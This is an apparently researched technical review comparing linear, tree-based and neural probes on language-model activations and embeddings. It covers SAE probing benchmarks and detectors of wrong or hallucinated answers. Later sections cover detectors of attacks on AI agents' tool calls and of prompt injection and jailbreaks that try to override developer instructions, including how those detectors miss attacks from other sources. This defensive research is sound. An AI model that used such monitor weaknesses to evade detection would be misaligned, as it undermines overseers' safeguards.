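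The ranges also limit what XGBoost can represent. An ensemble of 250 trees of depth 5 uses at most 1,250 coordinates for any one example, about a third of the activation. This is a handicap if the signal is spread thinly over all the coordinates.

The rule for choosing among the ten settings depended on the number of training examples:

| Training examples | How the setting was chosen |
|---|---|
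| 3 or fewer | Highest AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Cross-validation, holding out two examples at a time |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | One split, 80% for training and 20% for validation |

With 1,024 examples, the last rule leaves about 205 for validation. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.9, its score on those examples has a standard error of about 0.02, so validation can't reliably distinguish two probes whose AUROCs differ by 0.005. With two or three examples the problem is worse, because nearly any probe can rank its own training data perfectly.

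### The quiver of arrows

A person building a monitor has several methods to choose from and can't see the test data when choosing. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this situation with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow. For each task, it works as follows:

1. Train every method with its ten settings, and keep the setting with the highest validation AUROC.
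2. Among the methods, pick the one whose kept version has the highest validation AUROC.
3. Measure that single probe on the test set and record the result.
4. Add the SAE probes to the quiver, repeat the first three steps, and subtract the old test result from the new one.

Suppose that logistic regression, XGBoost and an MLP have validation AUROCs of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90, and test AUROCs of 0.905, 0.89 and 0.915. The procedure picks XGBoost because it has the highest validation AUROC, and records its test AUROC of 0.89. Someone who looked at the test scores first would pick the MLP and report 0.915, but the validation scores gave no reason to choose it.

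This inflation depends on the size of the test set. If five probes all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and are tested on 100 balanced examples, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest of the five scores would average about 0.935. With 1,945 examples, the standard error falls to about 0.007 and the average highest score to about 0.908. Real probes share the same test examples, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. But it grows with the number of candidates, so picking the best of all 50 combinations of method and setting by test score would inflate the result further.

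Choosing by validation score can also pick a worse probe. Under standard conditions, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Each extra candidate adds another chance that a mediocre probe will get a lucky validation score. Adding XGBoost to a set that already includes a good logistic regression could have the same effect.

### How often logistic regression won

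With 1,024 training examples at layer 20, logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other method. The written results don't include a count, and with five methods, "most often" could mean well under half of the tasks. In an earlier blog post about the project, its two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, covered just over 60 of the datasets, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. They chose the best ordinary probe by test score to make the competition for SAEs as hard as possible, and simple logistic regression won "the majority of the time". They found this interesting given how much more capacity the nonlinear methods had.

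Counting wins gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.1. The paper's appendix lists AUROCs for 46 tasks, and last-token logistic regression scored at least 0.99 on 21 of them, so no classifier can beat it there by more than 0.01. We can call the property linearly available on those 21 tasks without knowing XGBoost's score.

The harder tasks are where a nonlinear probe could have made a difference. Logistic regression reached only 0.750 on whether a historical figure was a politician, 0.722 on hate speech, 0.695 on a set of commonsense questions and 0.618 on whether a medical text was about a digestive disease. The paper's tables don't give XGBoost's or the MLP's scores on individual tasks, so it's unclear whether they did better on these four. The low scores might be due to a nonlinear signal, noisy labels, or information missing from the last token.

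Some of the high scores may also have little to do with the property in the task's name. Logistic regression scored 0.975 on a task that asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. When they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. This confound directly affects a probe that reads the last token, so a win for logistic regression on such a task may show only that punctuation is linearly decodable.

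Labels were a problem too. In CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. An earlier check with human judges found 13% disagreement. A flexible classifier that fits CoLA's labels more closely therefore isn't necessarily better at recognising grammar.

### Small, unbalanced and mislabeled training sets

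The remaining experiments made the training conditions harder. Two of them used all five ordinary probes. One varied the number of training examples in 20 steps from 2 to 1,024. The other varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, with the same share in the test set. SAE probes brought no average improvement in either.

These two experiments tell us less about the ordinary probes, because the quiver's score is that of whichever method it picks. Subhash and Josh again provide the clearest evidence on small training sets, where they wrote of the "consistent dominance" of logistic regression. That fits the probes' different data requirements. With 30 examples, six-fold cross-validation trains on 25 at a time, which is very little for choosing tree splits among thousands of columns.

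For mislabeled and shifted data, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe instead of choosing among several probes by validation score. They reasoned that validation scores can't guide the choice when the validation labels are wrong or the test data come from a different distribution, so a practitioner would use the method that had worked best on other data. They flipped up to half of the training labels in the label-noise experiment. In the shift experiment they used eight altered test sets, with changes such as translating the prompts into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression did better on average in both. But the SAE probe is itself a logistic regression on selected latents, so both experiments compared two linear probes and give no evidence on whether XGBoost handles wrong labels or unfamiliar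 text better or worse.

### Attention pooling

All the results so far come from the last token. In an earlier experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset about bioweapons. Those probes used the whole prompt, taking each latent's highest value over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this max pooling on part of their benchmark, and the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat last-token ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

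The ordinary probes had no comparable way to use earlier tokens. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate, as Bricken and colleagues had done for their baseline, makes little sense if single coordinates carry no particular meaning. So Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe with two weight vectors, v and q. The first scores each token's activation xₜ, and the second decides how much each token counts:

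score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The weights aₜ add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average in which a few tokens can have most of the weight. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt, one token scores 50 and the rest score 0, so the plain mean is 0.05. If q·x is 10 for the important token and 0 for the others, that token gets a weight of 0.957 and the pooled score is 47.8. Each token's score is still a weighted sum of its coordinates, but the probe as a whole is no longer linear because the weights aₜ depend on the activations.

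When both sides could choose between last-token and pooled probes by validation score, the attention probe reduced the SAE win rate from 19.6% to 8.7%. These percentages are based on few tasks. The paper describes a random sample of 60, but its table lists 46, and 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7% correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

The scores on individual tasks show where pooling mattered:

| Task | Logistic regression, last token | SAE probe, max pooling | Attention probe |
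|---|---|---|---|
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Sad tweet | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Happy tweet | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Person is a singer | 0.959 | 0.862 | 0.928 |
| Two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.777 | 0.867 |

Last-token logistic regression scored lower than both alternatives on the first five tasks, by up to 0.09, and higher than both on the last two. Over all 46 tasks, the attention probe scored higher than last-token logistic regression on 18, lower on 21 and the same to three decimals on 7. Its gains were larger than its losses, but the average difference was only about 0.006. Attention pooling is therefore worth trying on each task, but it isn't a general replacement for the last token. A plausible reason is that a hateful or sad word can appear anywhere in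 a tweet, while the model can judge whether two sentences match only after reading both.

The gain of 0.09 on the Manhattan task didn't require trees or a hidden layer. A researcher who had tried only last-token probes might have blamed the low score on the limits of linear classifiers and switched to XGBoost, even though the missing information was at other tokens. But the experiment didn't test XGBoost on pooled activations, so it can't show which change would have helped more.

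In a follow-up on 12 of the datasets, again with Gemma-2-9B, Kramár and colleagues trained attention probes that first pass each token through an MLP. The median AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.944 for the original logistic regression. On a dataset of everyday moral judgments, last-token logistic regression had scored 0.833 and the original attention probe 0.860, while the version with an MLP scored 0.94. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP's extra capacity may explain its improvement over the original attention probe. If so, the nonlinear step added more on this task than pooling did, though their training procedure was also different.

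In the same follow-up, Kramár and colleagues also trained a linear probe with their own software. Its median AUROC was 0.814, 0.13 below that of the earlier logistic regression. They blame the learning rates and regularisation, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. The gap between the two linear probes is about four times the gap between logistic regression and the attention probes. If they had compared the attention probes only with their own linear probe, the properties would have looked far less linear than they are.

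### Gaps in the comparison

XGBoost, by contrast, may be undertuned here, since its tuning used ten random draws from eight settings. Its losses to logistic regression are therefore weak evidence that the activations contain no nonlinear signal. An RBF SVM would have been a useful addition, because it doesn't split on single coordinates as trees do. KNN doesn't either, but it weights every direction equally, including irrelevant ones.

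Kantamneni and colleagues also didn't test XGBoost on SAE latents, where they used only logistic regression. Trees do best when individual features are meaningful, as some latents are. One latent that responds to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.999 on the "living room" task, so a tree with a single split would have been nearly perfect. Logistic regression on raw activations reached 1.000 on that task, so XGBoost on latents could not have improved on it, but it might have done so on harder tasks.

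A reader of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, objected to the use of a single layer. The reader argued that a concept might depend on a few clean linear features at one layer but only on many weakly related ones at layer 20. Ordinary probes could still combine the weak features or use nonlinearities, while an SAE probe with a few latents could not. One reply accepted the point in principle but doubted that it made a big difference. The objection also applies to comparisons between classifier families, since a nonlinear probe that does better at layer 20 might have no advantage at a layer where the concept is easier to read.

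The comparison used only AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks examples, so it doesn't cover the quality of the probabilities. XGBoost can rank examples well and still give very inaccurate probabilities with some of the settings in the ranges that Kantamneni and colleagues searched. With balanced classes, a learning rate of 0.001 and 250 trees, it can't give any example a probability above about 0.62.

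### Later use of the benchmark

The tasks are now available as a Python package, *SAE Probes*, mainly for scoring new sparse autoencoders. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study of spam detection, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) reused the original study's choice of layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and its method of selecting latents. They compared logistic regression, attention probes, SAE probes and a simple probe based on similarity to each class's average example. Neither they nor Kramár and colleagues tested trees or SVMs.

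Tyagi and Heimersheim tested a more extreme imbalance than the original benchmark, with 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. For the five best probes, using all the ordinary emails instead of an equal number of each kind raised AUROC by 0.045 on average. In their main experiments they fixed every setting in advance, with C = 1 for logistic regression, because someone with three examples of a rare behaviour can't spare any for validation. Without validation data, logistic regression has one main setting to guess, while XGBoost, as Kantamneni and colleagues tuned it, has eight.

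## Detecting wrong answers: the best classifier changes with the task

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports XGBoost's scores on two tasks in which the probe has to predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. XGBoost had the highest AUROC on one task and logistic regression had the highest on the other. The published results for the 113 datasets don't include XGBoost's score on each task.

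Li and colleagues tested logistic regression with either an L2 or an L1 penalty, XGBoost and an MLP on activations from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did not test SVMs or random forests, but the calibration section covers random forests for answer uncertainty.

### Invented identifiers and multiple-choice answers

In the identifier task, the model reads about an attack technique or a software weakness and must give its identifier in ATT&CK or CWE, two public catalogues used in computer security. A response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, but a real identifier counts as correct even if it's the wrong one. The dataset has 8,664 responses to 1,508 prompts, up to six per prompt, and 693 responses (8.0%) contain an invented identifier.

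The other task uses 1,750 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, with one response each. The model chose a wrong option on 318 of them (18.2%).

Li and colleagues chose the 20th of the model's 28 layers in advance and used its activations, each a vector of 3,584 numbers. For identifiers, they averaged the activations over all the identifier tokens in a response, while for multiple choice they used only the activation at the answer letter. The two tasks therefore differ in how the activations were pooled and in what the probe has to predict.

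They tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same fold, and chose their settings with an inner three-fold cross-validation. They repeated this with three different splits of the data and averaged the AUROCs. Each probe trained on about 6,900 identifier responses or 1,400 multiple-choice questions.

### Scores from activations alone

| Probe | Settings searched | AUROC, identifiers | AUROC, multiple choice |
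|---|---|---|---|
| L2 logistic regression | C from 0.01 to 10 | 0.9438 | 0.8292 |
| L2 logistic regression, wide range | C from 0.001 to 10,000 | 0.9482 | 0.8292 |
| L1 logistic regression | C from 0.01 to 10 | 0.9328 | 0.8030 |
| L1 logistic regression, wide range | C from 0.01 to 10,000 | 0.9193 | 0.8030 |
| XGBoost | Depth 3 or 6; 200 or 1,000 trees | 0.9586 | 0.8085 |
| MLP | Up to 5 or 50 epochs; three penalties | 0.9330 | 0.7826 |

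XGBoost's AUROC is 0.0104 higher than that of the best logistic regression on identifiers and 0.0207 lower on multiple choice. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences. By a standard approximation, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.006 for identifiers and 0.015 for multiple choice, so the gaps are only about 1.7 and 1.4 times the standard error of a single score. The probes score the same responses, so their errors partly cancel in a comparison, but several responses to one prompt carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The reversal could be partly due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain the MLP's deficit of 0.0466 on multiple choice.

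Tuning accounts for some of XGBoost's lead. On identifiers, the original search for the L2 penalty picked the largest C available, 10, all 60 times. With the wider range, it picked C = 100 in 54 of 60 cases, and XGBoost's lead shrank from 0.0148 to 0.0104. These values of C look large because Li and colleagues divide every standardised column by √3,584. On ordinary standardised columns, C = 100 is equivalent to 100/3,584, or about 0.03.

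A wider search didn't always help. With the L1 penalty, it lowered the identifier AUROC by 0.0135, so the inner cross-validation must have selected settings that did worse on the test folds.

The MLP may have needed more training on identifiers. The search chose the 50-epoch limit in all 15 final fits, and at least one run failed to converge in 165 of the 180 validation records for that limit. On multiple choice, the search chose 5 epochs in 12 of 15 fits, so the MLP doesn't seem to have needed longer training there.

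XGBoost was tested with only four combinations of settings, all at a learning rate of 0.1. But 1,000 trees of depth 6 can use every coordinate of the activation, unlike the smaller ensembles in the 113-dataset comparison.

### What activations add to the output

Someone who wants to catch errors can usually see the model's answer, and perhaps its token probabilities too. A probe is useful to that person only if it adds something. To measure this, Li and colleagues first built a baseline from five kinds of information:

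- the identifier or answer letter itself
- surface features, such as length
- the text of the response or chosen option
- generation signals, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
- the prompt

An L2 logistic regression turns each kind into a score, and another logistic regression combines the five scores. The combining classifier learns only from scores on examples that the earlier classifiers hadn't trained on, since scores on their own training examples would look too good. Li and colleagues then add the probe's score as a sixth input and train the combining classifier again. The gain is

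gain = AUROC(output and activations) − AUROC(output only)

The baseline reached 0.9889 on identifiers and 0.8198 on multiple choice. The probes added the following, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Probe | Gain, identifiers | Gain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| L2 logistic regression, wide range | 0.0021 (0.0008 to 0.0037) | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.0017 (0.0006 to 0.0029) | 0.0247 (0.0151 to 0.0345) |
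| XGBoost | 0.0021 (0.0009 to 0.0035) | 0.0228 (0.0134 to 0.0326) |
| MLP | 0.0024 (0.0009 to 0.0043) | 0.0045 (−0.0005 to 0.0095) |

XGBoost no longer leads on identifiers, as it and the wide-range logistic regression both raise the AUROC to 0.9910. The MLP, which by itself scored lower than either, raises it slightly more, although the intervals overlap almost completely.

Pairing each of the 693 errors with each of the 7,971 other responses gives about 5.5 million pairs. The baseline puts roughly 61,000 of these in the wrong order, and adding either probe cuts that to about 50,000, which corresponds to the gain of 0.0021.

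The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. For identifiers, Li and colleagues drew 1,508 prompts at random with replacement, took all the responses to each, and computed the AUROCs of the probe and the baseline on that sample. They did this 20,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the differences. An unusually easy sample raises both AUROCs, so it changes the difference much less. They didn't retrain the probes for each draw, so the intervals leave out the variation that comes from different training data. The intervals also compare each probe with the baseline, not with the other probes, so the overlap between XGBoost and logistic regression on multiple choice doesn't show which of them adds more.

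There are two likely reasons why XGBoost's lead vanished. The first is that a baseline of 0.9889 leaves at most 0.0111 to gain. Logistic regression closed about 19% of that gap on identifiers and 16% of the much larger gap on multiple choice, so relative to the possible gain it did about equally well on both tasks. The second is that XGBoost may have duplicated information in the baseline. The identifier's text alone predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.9826, better than XGBoost does from activations. If XGBoost's extra accuracy came from telling identifiers apart, the baseline already had that information.

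The gain also depends heavily on the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from the multiple-choice baseline, its AUROC fell to 0.5684 and the gain from L2 logistic regression rose from 0.0289 to 0.2567. But the combined classifier's AUROC fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251, so ranking methods by gain alone would favor the worse detector.

Even the full multiple-choice baseline is slightly weak, because the generation signals alone score 0.8256, a little more than all five kinds of information together. Logistic regression's gain over the generation signals alone is 0.0231 instead of 0.0289, and the MLP's gain disappears because its combined classifier scores 0.8242.

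Li and colleagues tested only L2 logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the multiple-choice gain was 0.0596. Llama's responses tend to include an explanation and have a median length of 886 characters, whereas Qwen's are usually a single letter. Adding the full response to Llama's baseline cut the gain to 0.0387.

The identifier gains are small enough for a processing error to matter. Li and colleagues found that their code had skipped invalid token probabilities when computing the generation signals for Qwen. Fixing this raised the gain from the original L2 probe by 0.0012, from 0.0016 to 0.0028. That increase is larger than the 0.0007 difference between the smallest and largest identifier gains in the table.

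### Possible reasons for the reversal

Shared identifiers are an obvious possible explanation. No prompt appears in both training and test data, but the same identifier often does, so a probe can score well by learning which identifiers are invented. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by putting all responses linked by a shared prompt or identifier on the same side of the split. This didn't work because 8,595 of the 8,664 responses were linked in a single group.

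Li and colleagues then divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on one block at a time, counting only the identifiers in that block. The AUROC of L2 logistic regression fell from 0.9438 to 0.8319, and that of the baseline fell from 0.9889 to 0.8094. Both are close to the multiple-choice scores. This split also changed the labels and activations and reduced the number of usable responses to 6,085, so shared identifiers may not explain the whole drop. They didn't run XGBoost on this split, so it is unclear whether it would keep its lead.

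It isn't clear that memorising identifiers would favour XGBoost. The responses contain 889 distinct identifiers and an activation has 3,584 coordinates, so a linear rule can give almost any set of labels to the average activations of those identifiers. Sharing is a good explanation for the high scores of all the probes, but only a conjectural one for XGBoost's lead.

Trees might also handle averaging better, though this is again conjecture. A response is an error if any of its identifiers is invented, but the probe receives only the average activation over all of them, which dilutes the signal from an invented one. If one identifier in five is invented and each has the same number of tokens, the invented one gets a fifth of the weight in the average.

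In one experiment, Li and colleagues avoided averaging the activations. They wrote a separate statement for each identifier, saying that it exists in the catalogue, and trained L2 logistic regression on the last-token activations of these statements. They then gave each response the highest score among its identifiers. The AUROC rose to 0.9780, compared with 0.9586 for XGBoost on the averaged activations. However, about 93 to 94% of the test statements were also in the training data word for word. Identical statements have identical activations and labels, so the probe could have memorized many of the labels. A linear probe can outperform XGBoost when given different activations, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding the average.

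Sample size may also explain the difference. The identifier task has about 1.9 training responses per coordinate, while the multiple-choice task has only 0.4, and the artificial dataset showed that trees need many examples to find a diffuse signal. But the identifier data are more limited than the ratio suggests, because only 345 of the 1,508 prompts produced any errors. Training XGBoost on just 1,400 identifier responses would test directly whether it falls behind the other classifiers when data are scarce. Li and colleagues didn't do this, so the sample-size explanation remains a plausible conjecture.

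The reversal also comes from one layer of one model, since the Llama experiments didn't include XGBoost.

### Linear probes and MLPs on supplied answers

Other studies of answer correctness mostly compare linear probes with MLPs and leave out trees and SVMs. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested linear probes and MLPs on three quantised models of seven to eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Quantised models store their weights with fewer bits, here four, to fit on cheaper graphics cards. The four datasets contain true and false answers or claims, and the probes read the activation at the last token.

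In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs of the linear probe and the MLP differed by at most 0.01:

| Dataset | Linear probe, range over three models | MLP, range over three models | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.904 to 0.915 | 0.908 to 0.925 | 0.010 |
| HaluEval (questions with a supporting text) | 0.997 to 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921 to 0.960 | 0.927 to 0.959 | 0.006 |
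| Synthetic facts | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.001 |

Each dataset had 400 items, but only 80 were used for testing. At an AUROC of 0.915, that gives a standard error of about 0.03, so an MLP advantage of 0.02 on TruthfulQA could easily go undetected. On HaluEval and the synthetic facts, the linear probe's AUROC was so close to 1 that the MLP had almost no room to improve on it.

Aiersilan also balanced the split by class without keeping answers to the same question together. The synthetic set has 200 true items drawn from only 78 facts, so unless the wording varies, many items must be repeats and could appear in both the training and test data.

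On the synthetic set, the linear probes reached 91.3 to 96.3% accuracy and the MLPs 97.5 to 99.2%, although by AUROC both ranked nearly every pair correctly. The linear probes' lower accuracy therefore came from where their scores fell relative to the threshold of 0.5. A possible cause is short training, since 280 examples in batches of 128 for 30 epochs allow at most 90 updates. The accuracy gap alone is not enough to conclude that the synthetic facts need a nonlinear probe.

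Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found an even closer match with more data. They used three language models and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples, again with supplied answers. In all nine combinations, an MLP with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of L2 logistic regression, and both averaged 0.952.

Their results also show how much a comparison can depend on the penalty. These are average AUROCs for instruction-tuned versions of the models, at the best layer:

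| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, C = 1 | 0.935 |
| MLP on 64 principal components | 0.938 |
| MLP on the full activation | 0.950 |
| Logistic regression, C = 0.001 | 0.957 |

Logistic regression scores 0.015 below the full MLP with scikit-learn's default of C = 1, but 0.007 above it with a penalty a thousand times stronger. Both comparisons use the same activations, so the MLP's apparent advantage at C = 1 is no evidence of a nonlinear signal.

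Lee, Seo and Lim also argue for linearity by showing that the AUROC of logistic regression fell to 0.499 after they removed the direction that joins the average activations of the two classes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because logistic regression always finds no signal when the two training averages coincide, as in the exclusive-or example. An MLP might still have found a signal in the remaining activations.

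### Answers the model writes itself

A probe on supplied answers tests whether activations differ between true and false text that someone else wrote. Detecting a model's own mistakes may be a different problem. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee, Seo and Lim applied the direction between true and false supplied answers to TruthfulQA to 817 answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.943 for a probe on the supplied answers. The close match between linear probes and MLPs on supplied answers therefore may not carry over to generated ones. However, the pilot doesn't show that generated answers need a nonlinear probe, because a new linear probe trained on them might do well.

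Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, used a probe to predict, before the model answers a question, how often it would be right. They measured the true rate by sampling 100 of the model's answers to each question. They worked with three models and seven datasets, with 348 to 12,000 training questions per dataset, and averaged the activations at the last token of the question over all layers. They also tried two-layer MLPs and report that these performed no differently from linear probes. That agrees with the results on supplied answers, but they give no scores for the MLPs, so the size of any difference is unknown.

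*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) compares linear and MLP probes that score each token to detect invented names, dates and citations in generated text. The MLP had a higher AUROC on three of four datasets, including LongFact, a set of long factual answers (0.953 against 0.902), and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (0.922 against 0.834). The linear probe had the higher AUROC on HealthBench, a set of medical questions (0.965 against 0.955).

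The reported AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimals for all eight probes, which is almost impossible for two different measures, so at least one column is probably wrong. Liang and Wang also present a four-part training loss as part of the MLP method. Removing one part lowered the AUROC by 0.372, about four times the largest gap between the MLP and the linear probe. Unless both probes were trained with the same loss, the comparison can't separate the effect of the hidden layers from that of the loss. Liang and Wang also describe the language model as frozen but mention trainable adapters inside it.

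Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found that linear probes on single tokens reached AUROCs above 0.85 on long answers. When they trained small adapters in the model along with the probe, the AUROCs rose above 0.89. That improvement is useful for detection, but because adapters change the activations, it doesn't show that the original activations held a signal that a linear probe had missed.

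## Embeddings and attention summaries: where tree ensembles do well

XGBoost's lead on invented identifiers was only about 0.01 in AUROC. Tree ensembles have had much larger leads in some studies where the classifier's input isn't the language model's activations. Several of these studies use text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Others use summary features, which researchers calculate from a model's internals, such as the average attention weight from each token to itself.

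### Embeddings of tool calls

One of the largest gaps appears in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), which compares XGBoost, random forests, logistic regression and a linear SVM. The classifiers try to detect attacks on AI agents from records of the tools the agents call, such as file systems and databases. In an attacked session, someone has altered what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, or both.

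A small sentence encoder turns the arguments and the response of each call into 384 numbers apiece. Zavrak takes the mean and the maximum of each number over all the calls in a session, which gives 1,536 columns. These are the AUROCs:

| Dataset | Sessions | XGBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 4,402 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| ATBench | 999 | 0.758 | 0.784 | 0.743 | 0.729 |
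| Combined, with extra benign sessions | 6,233 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

On RAS-Eval, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.058, even though the training and test sessions came from different tasks. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the linear baseline may have been weak. Zavrak tuned none of the classifiers, used C = 1 for logistic regression and mentions no standardisation. The encoder's vectors have length 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√384, or 0.05. At that scale, C = 1 is equivalent to C of about 0.003 on standardised columns, a penalty roughly ten times stronger than the one Li and colleagues' search chose for activations in the identifier task. Trees don't have this problem because their splits don't depend on the scale of the features.

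RAS-Eval also has a possible confound. All its attacks target one model, GLM-4-Flash, while its benign sessions come from eight models, so a classifier could do well by recognising how GLM-4-Flash writes. Zavrak could not identify the model from metadata such as tool names, but acknowledges that the embeddings might reveal it. In ATBench, safe and unsafe sessions come from the same curated collection, and the leads over logistic regression are smaller: 0.041 for the forest and 0.015 for XGBoost. With about 200 test sessions per split, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

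### Prompt injection

An earlier study also favoured trees. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 prompts, of which 23.5% were malicious attempts to override a developer's instructions. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and random forests on embeddings from three models, and the forest did best on all three. The first three rows below are their scores on embeddings from OpenAI, and the last two are rates that these scores imply:

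| | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported AUC | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| Reported precision | 0.793 | 0.832 | 0.867 |
| Reported recall | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.870 |
| Malicious prompts caught (implied) | 32% | 51% | 56% |
| Benign prompts flagged (implied) | 4.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% |

The random forest's precision and recall are about 3 points higher than XGBoost's and 6 to 7 points higher than logistic regression's. These figures can't be for malicious prompts alone, because if logistic regression caught 81% of malicious prompts with 79% precision, its AUROC would be at least 0.75, and the reported AUROC is 0.637.

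The figures are consistent if precision and recall are averages over both classes, weighted by class size, and if the AUC was computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. On that reading, labeling every prompt "benign" would give a recall of 0.765. The reported AUC would describe a single threshold, not how well the classifiers rank prompts. The forest still does better than the other two at that threshold, catching more malicious prompts and flagging fewer benign ones.

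Ayub and Majumdar don't mention any tuning, scaling or class weights. Their logistic regression probably used scikit-learn's default penalty. With about 374,000 training prompts, that penalty is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The random split is a bigger concern because a reworded copy of a training prompt could still end up in the test set, even though exact duplicates were removed. A random forest with deep trees can place such a copy in the same leaf as the original, while logistic regression, with 1,536 weights, has little capacity to memorise 374,000 prompts. Before deduplication, 97% of the prompts came from one source, so the test is also weak evidence of performance on prompts from elsewhere. In Zavrak's study, a neural network on embeddings scored 0.992 with a random split and 0.891 when the test tasks were new.

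No re-test of this ranking on the same prompts seems to have appeared. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) reuses the prompts and embeddings to test a different kind of detector, one that compares new prompts with a reference set of benign ones. Two studies with other prompts give mixed support for forests:

- Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, tuned forests, XGBoost and neural networks by grid search. Forests did best on three of four embeddings and a neural network on the fourth. They didn't test logistic regression or an SVM. Their best forest missed 22% of jailbreaks in their own test set and 81% in ToxicChat, a dataset from another source.
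- Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, trained seven classifiers on embeddings of 26,000 prompts. Logistic regression and the random forest both had an AUROC of 0.984, XGBoost had 0.985, and LightGBM, another boosting library, had 0.990. All the benign prompts came from one dataset, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise that dataset instead of harmful intent.

The forest's large lead in 2024 is therefore not a general result for text embeddings.

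### Topological summaries of attention

*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether code written by a language model will pass its tests, without running the code. Its features come from attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. A transformer layer has many attention heads, each with its own map. The idea is that code is more likely to be wrong when its tokens are only weakly connected to the prompt.

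For each head, the method defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention between them. It starts with all the prompt tokens in one group and each code token by itself, then links tokens from the shortest distance to the longest. The main feature is the sum of the distances at which groups of code tokens merge with each other or with the prompt. If two code tokens are 0.3 apart and the closer one is 0.4 from the prompt, they merge at 0.3 and join the prompt at 0.4, so the total is 0.7, or 0.35 per code token. A higher value means a weaker connection.

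Voronkova and colleagues compute this feature in both directions between prompt and code, along with a similar measure for loops. They also average the attention from each token to itself, separately for the prompt and the code. This gives six features per head, or 6,144 for CodeLlama-7B's 1,024 heads.

Their standard classifier is XGBoost without tuning. To check whether this choice mattered, they also trained logistic regression and an SVM with tuned penalties, plus an MLP with two hidden layers. They don't name the SVM's kernel. The data were 4,100 solutions to the 164 problems in HumanEval and 2,500 solutions to 500 problems in MBPP, from each of five models. All solutions to the same problem stayed in one cross-validation fold. Averaged over the five models, the AUROCs were:

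| Classifier | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.831 | 0.815 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 | 0.819 |
| SVM | 0.830 | 0.819 |
| MLP | 0.810 | 0.805 |

XGBoost and logistic regression were effectively tied. XGBoost led by 0.004 on HumanEval and trailed by 0.004 on MBPP, and it had the highest score of the four methods in only three of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. For individual models, the gap ranged from 0.038 in XGBoost's favour to 0.024 in favour of logistic regression, while their scores had standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.071 across folds.

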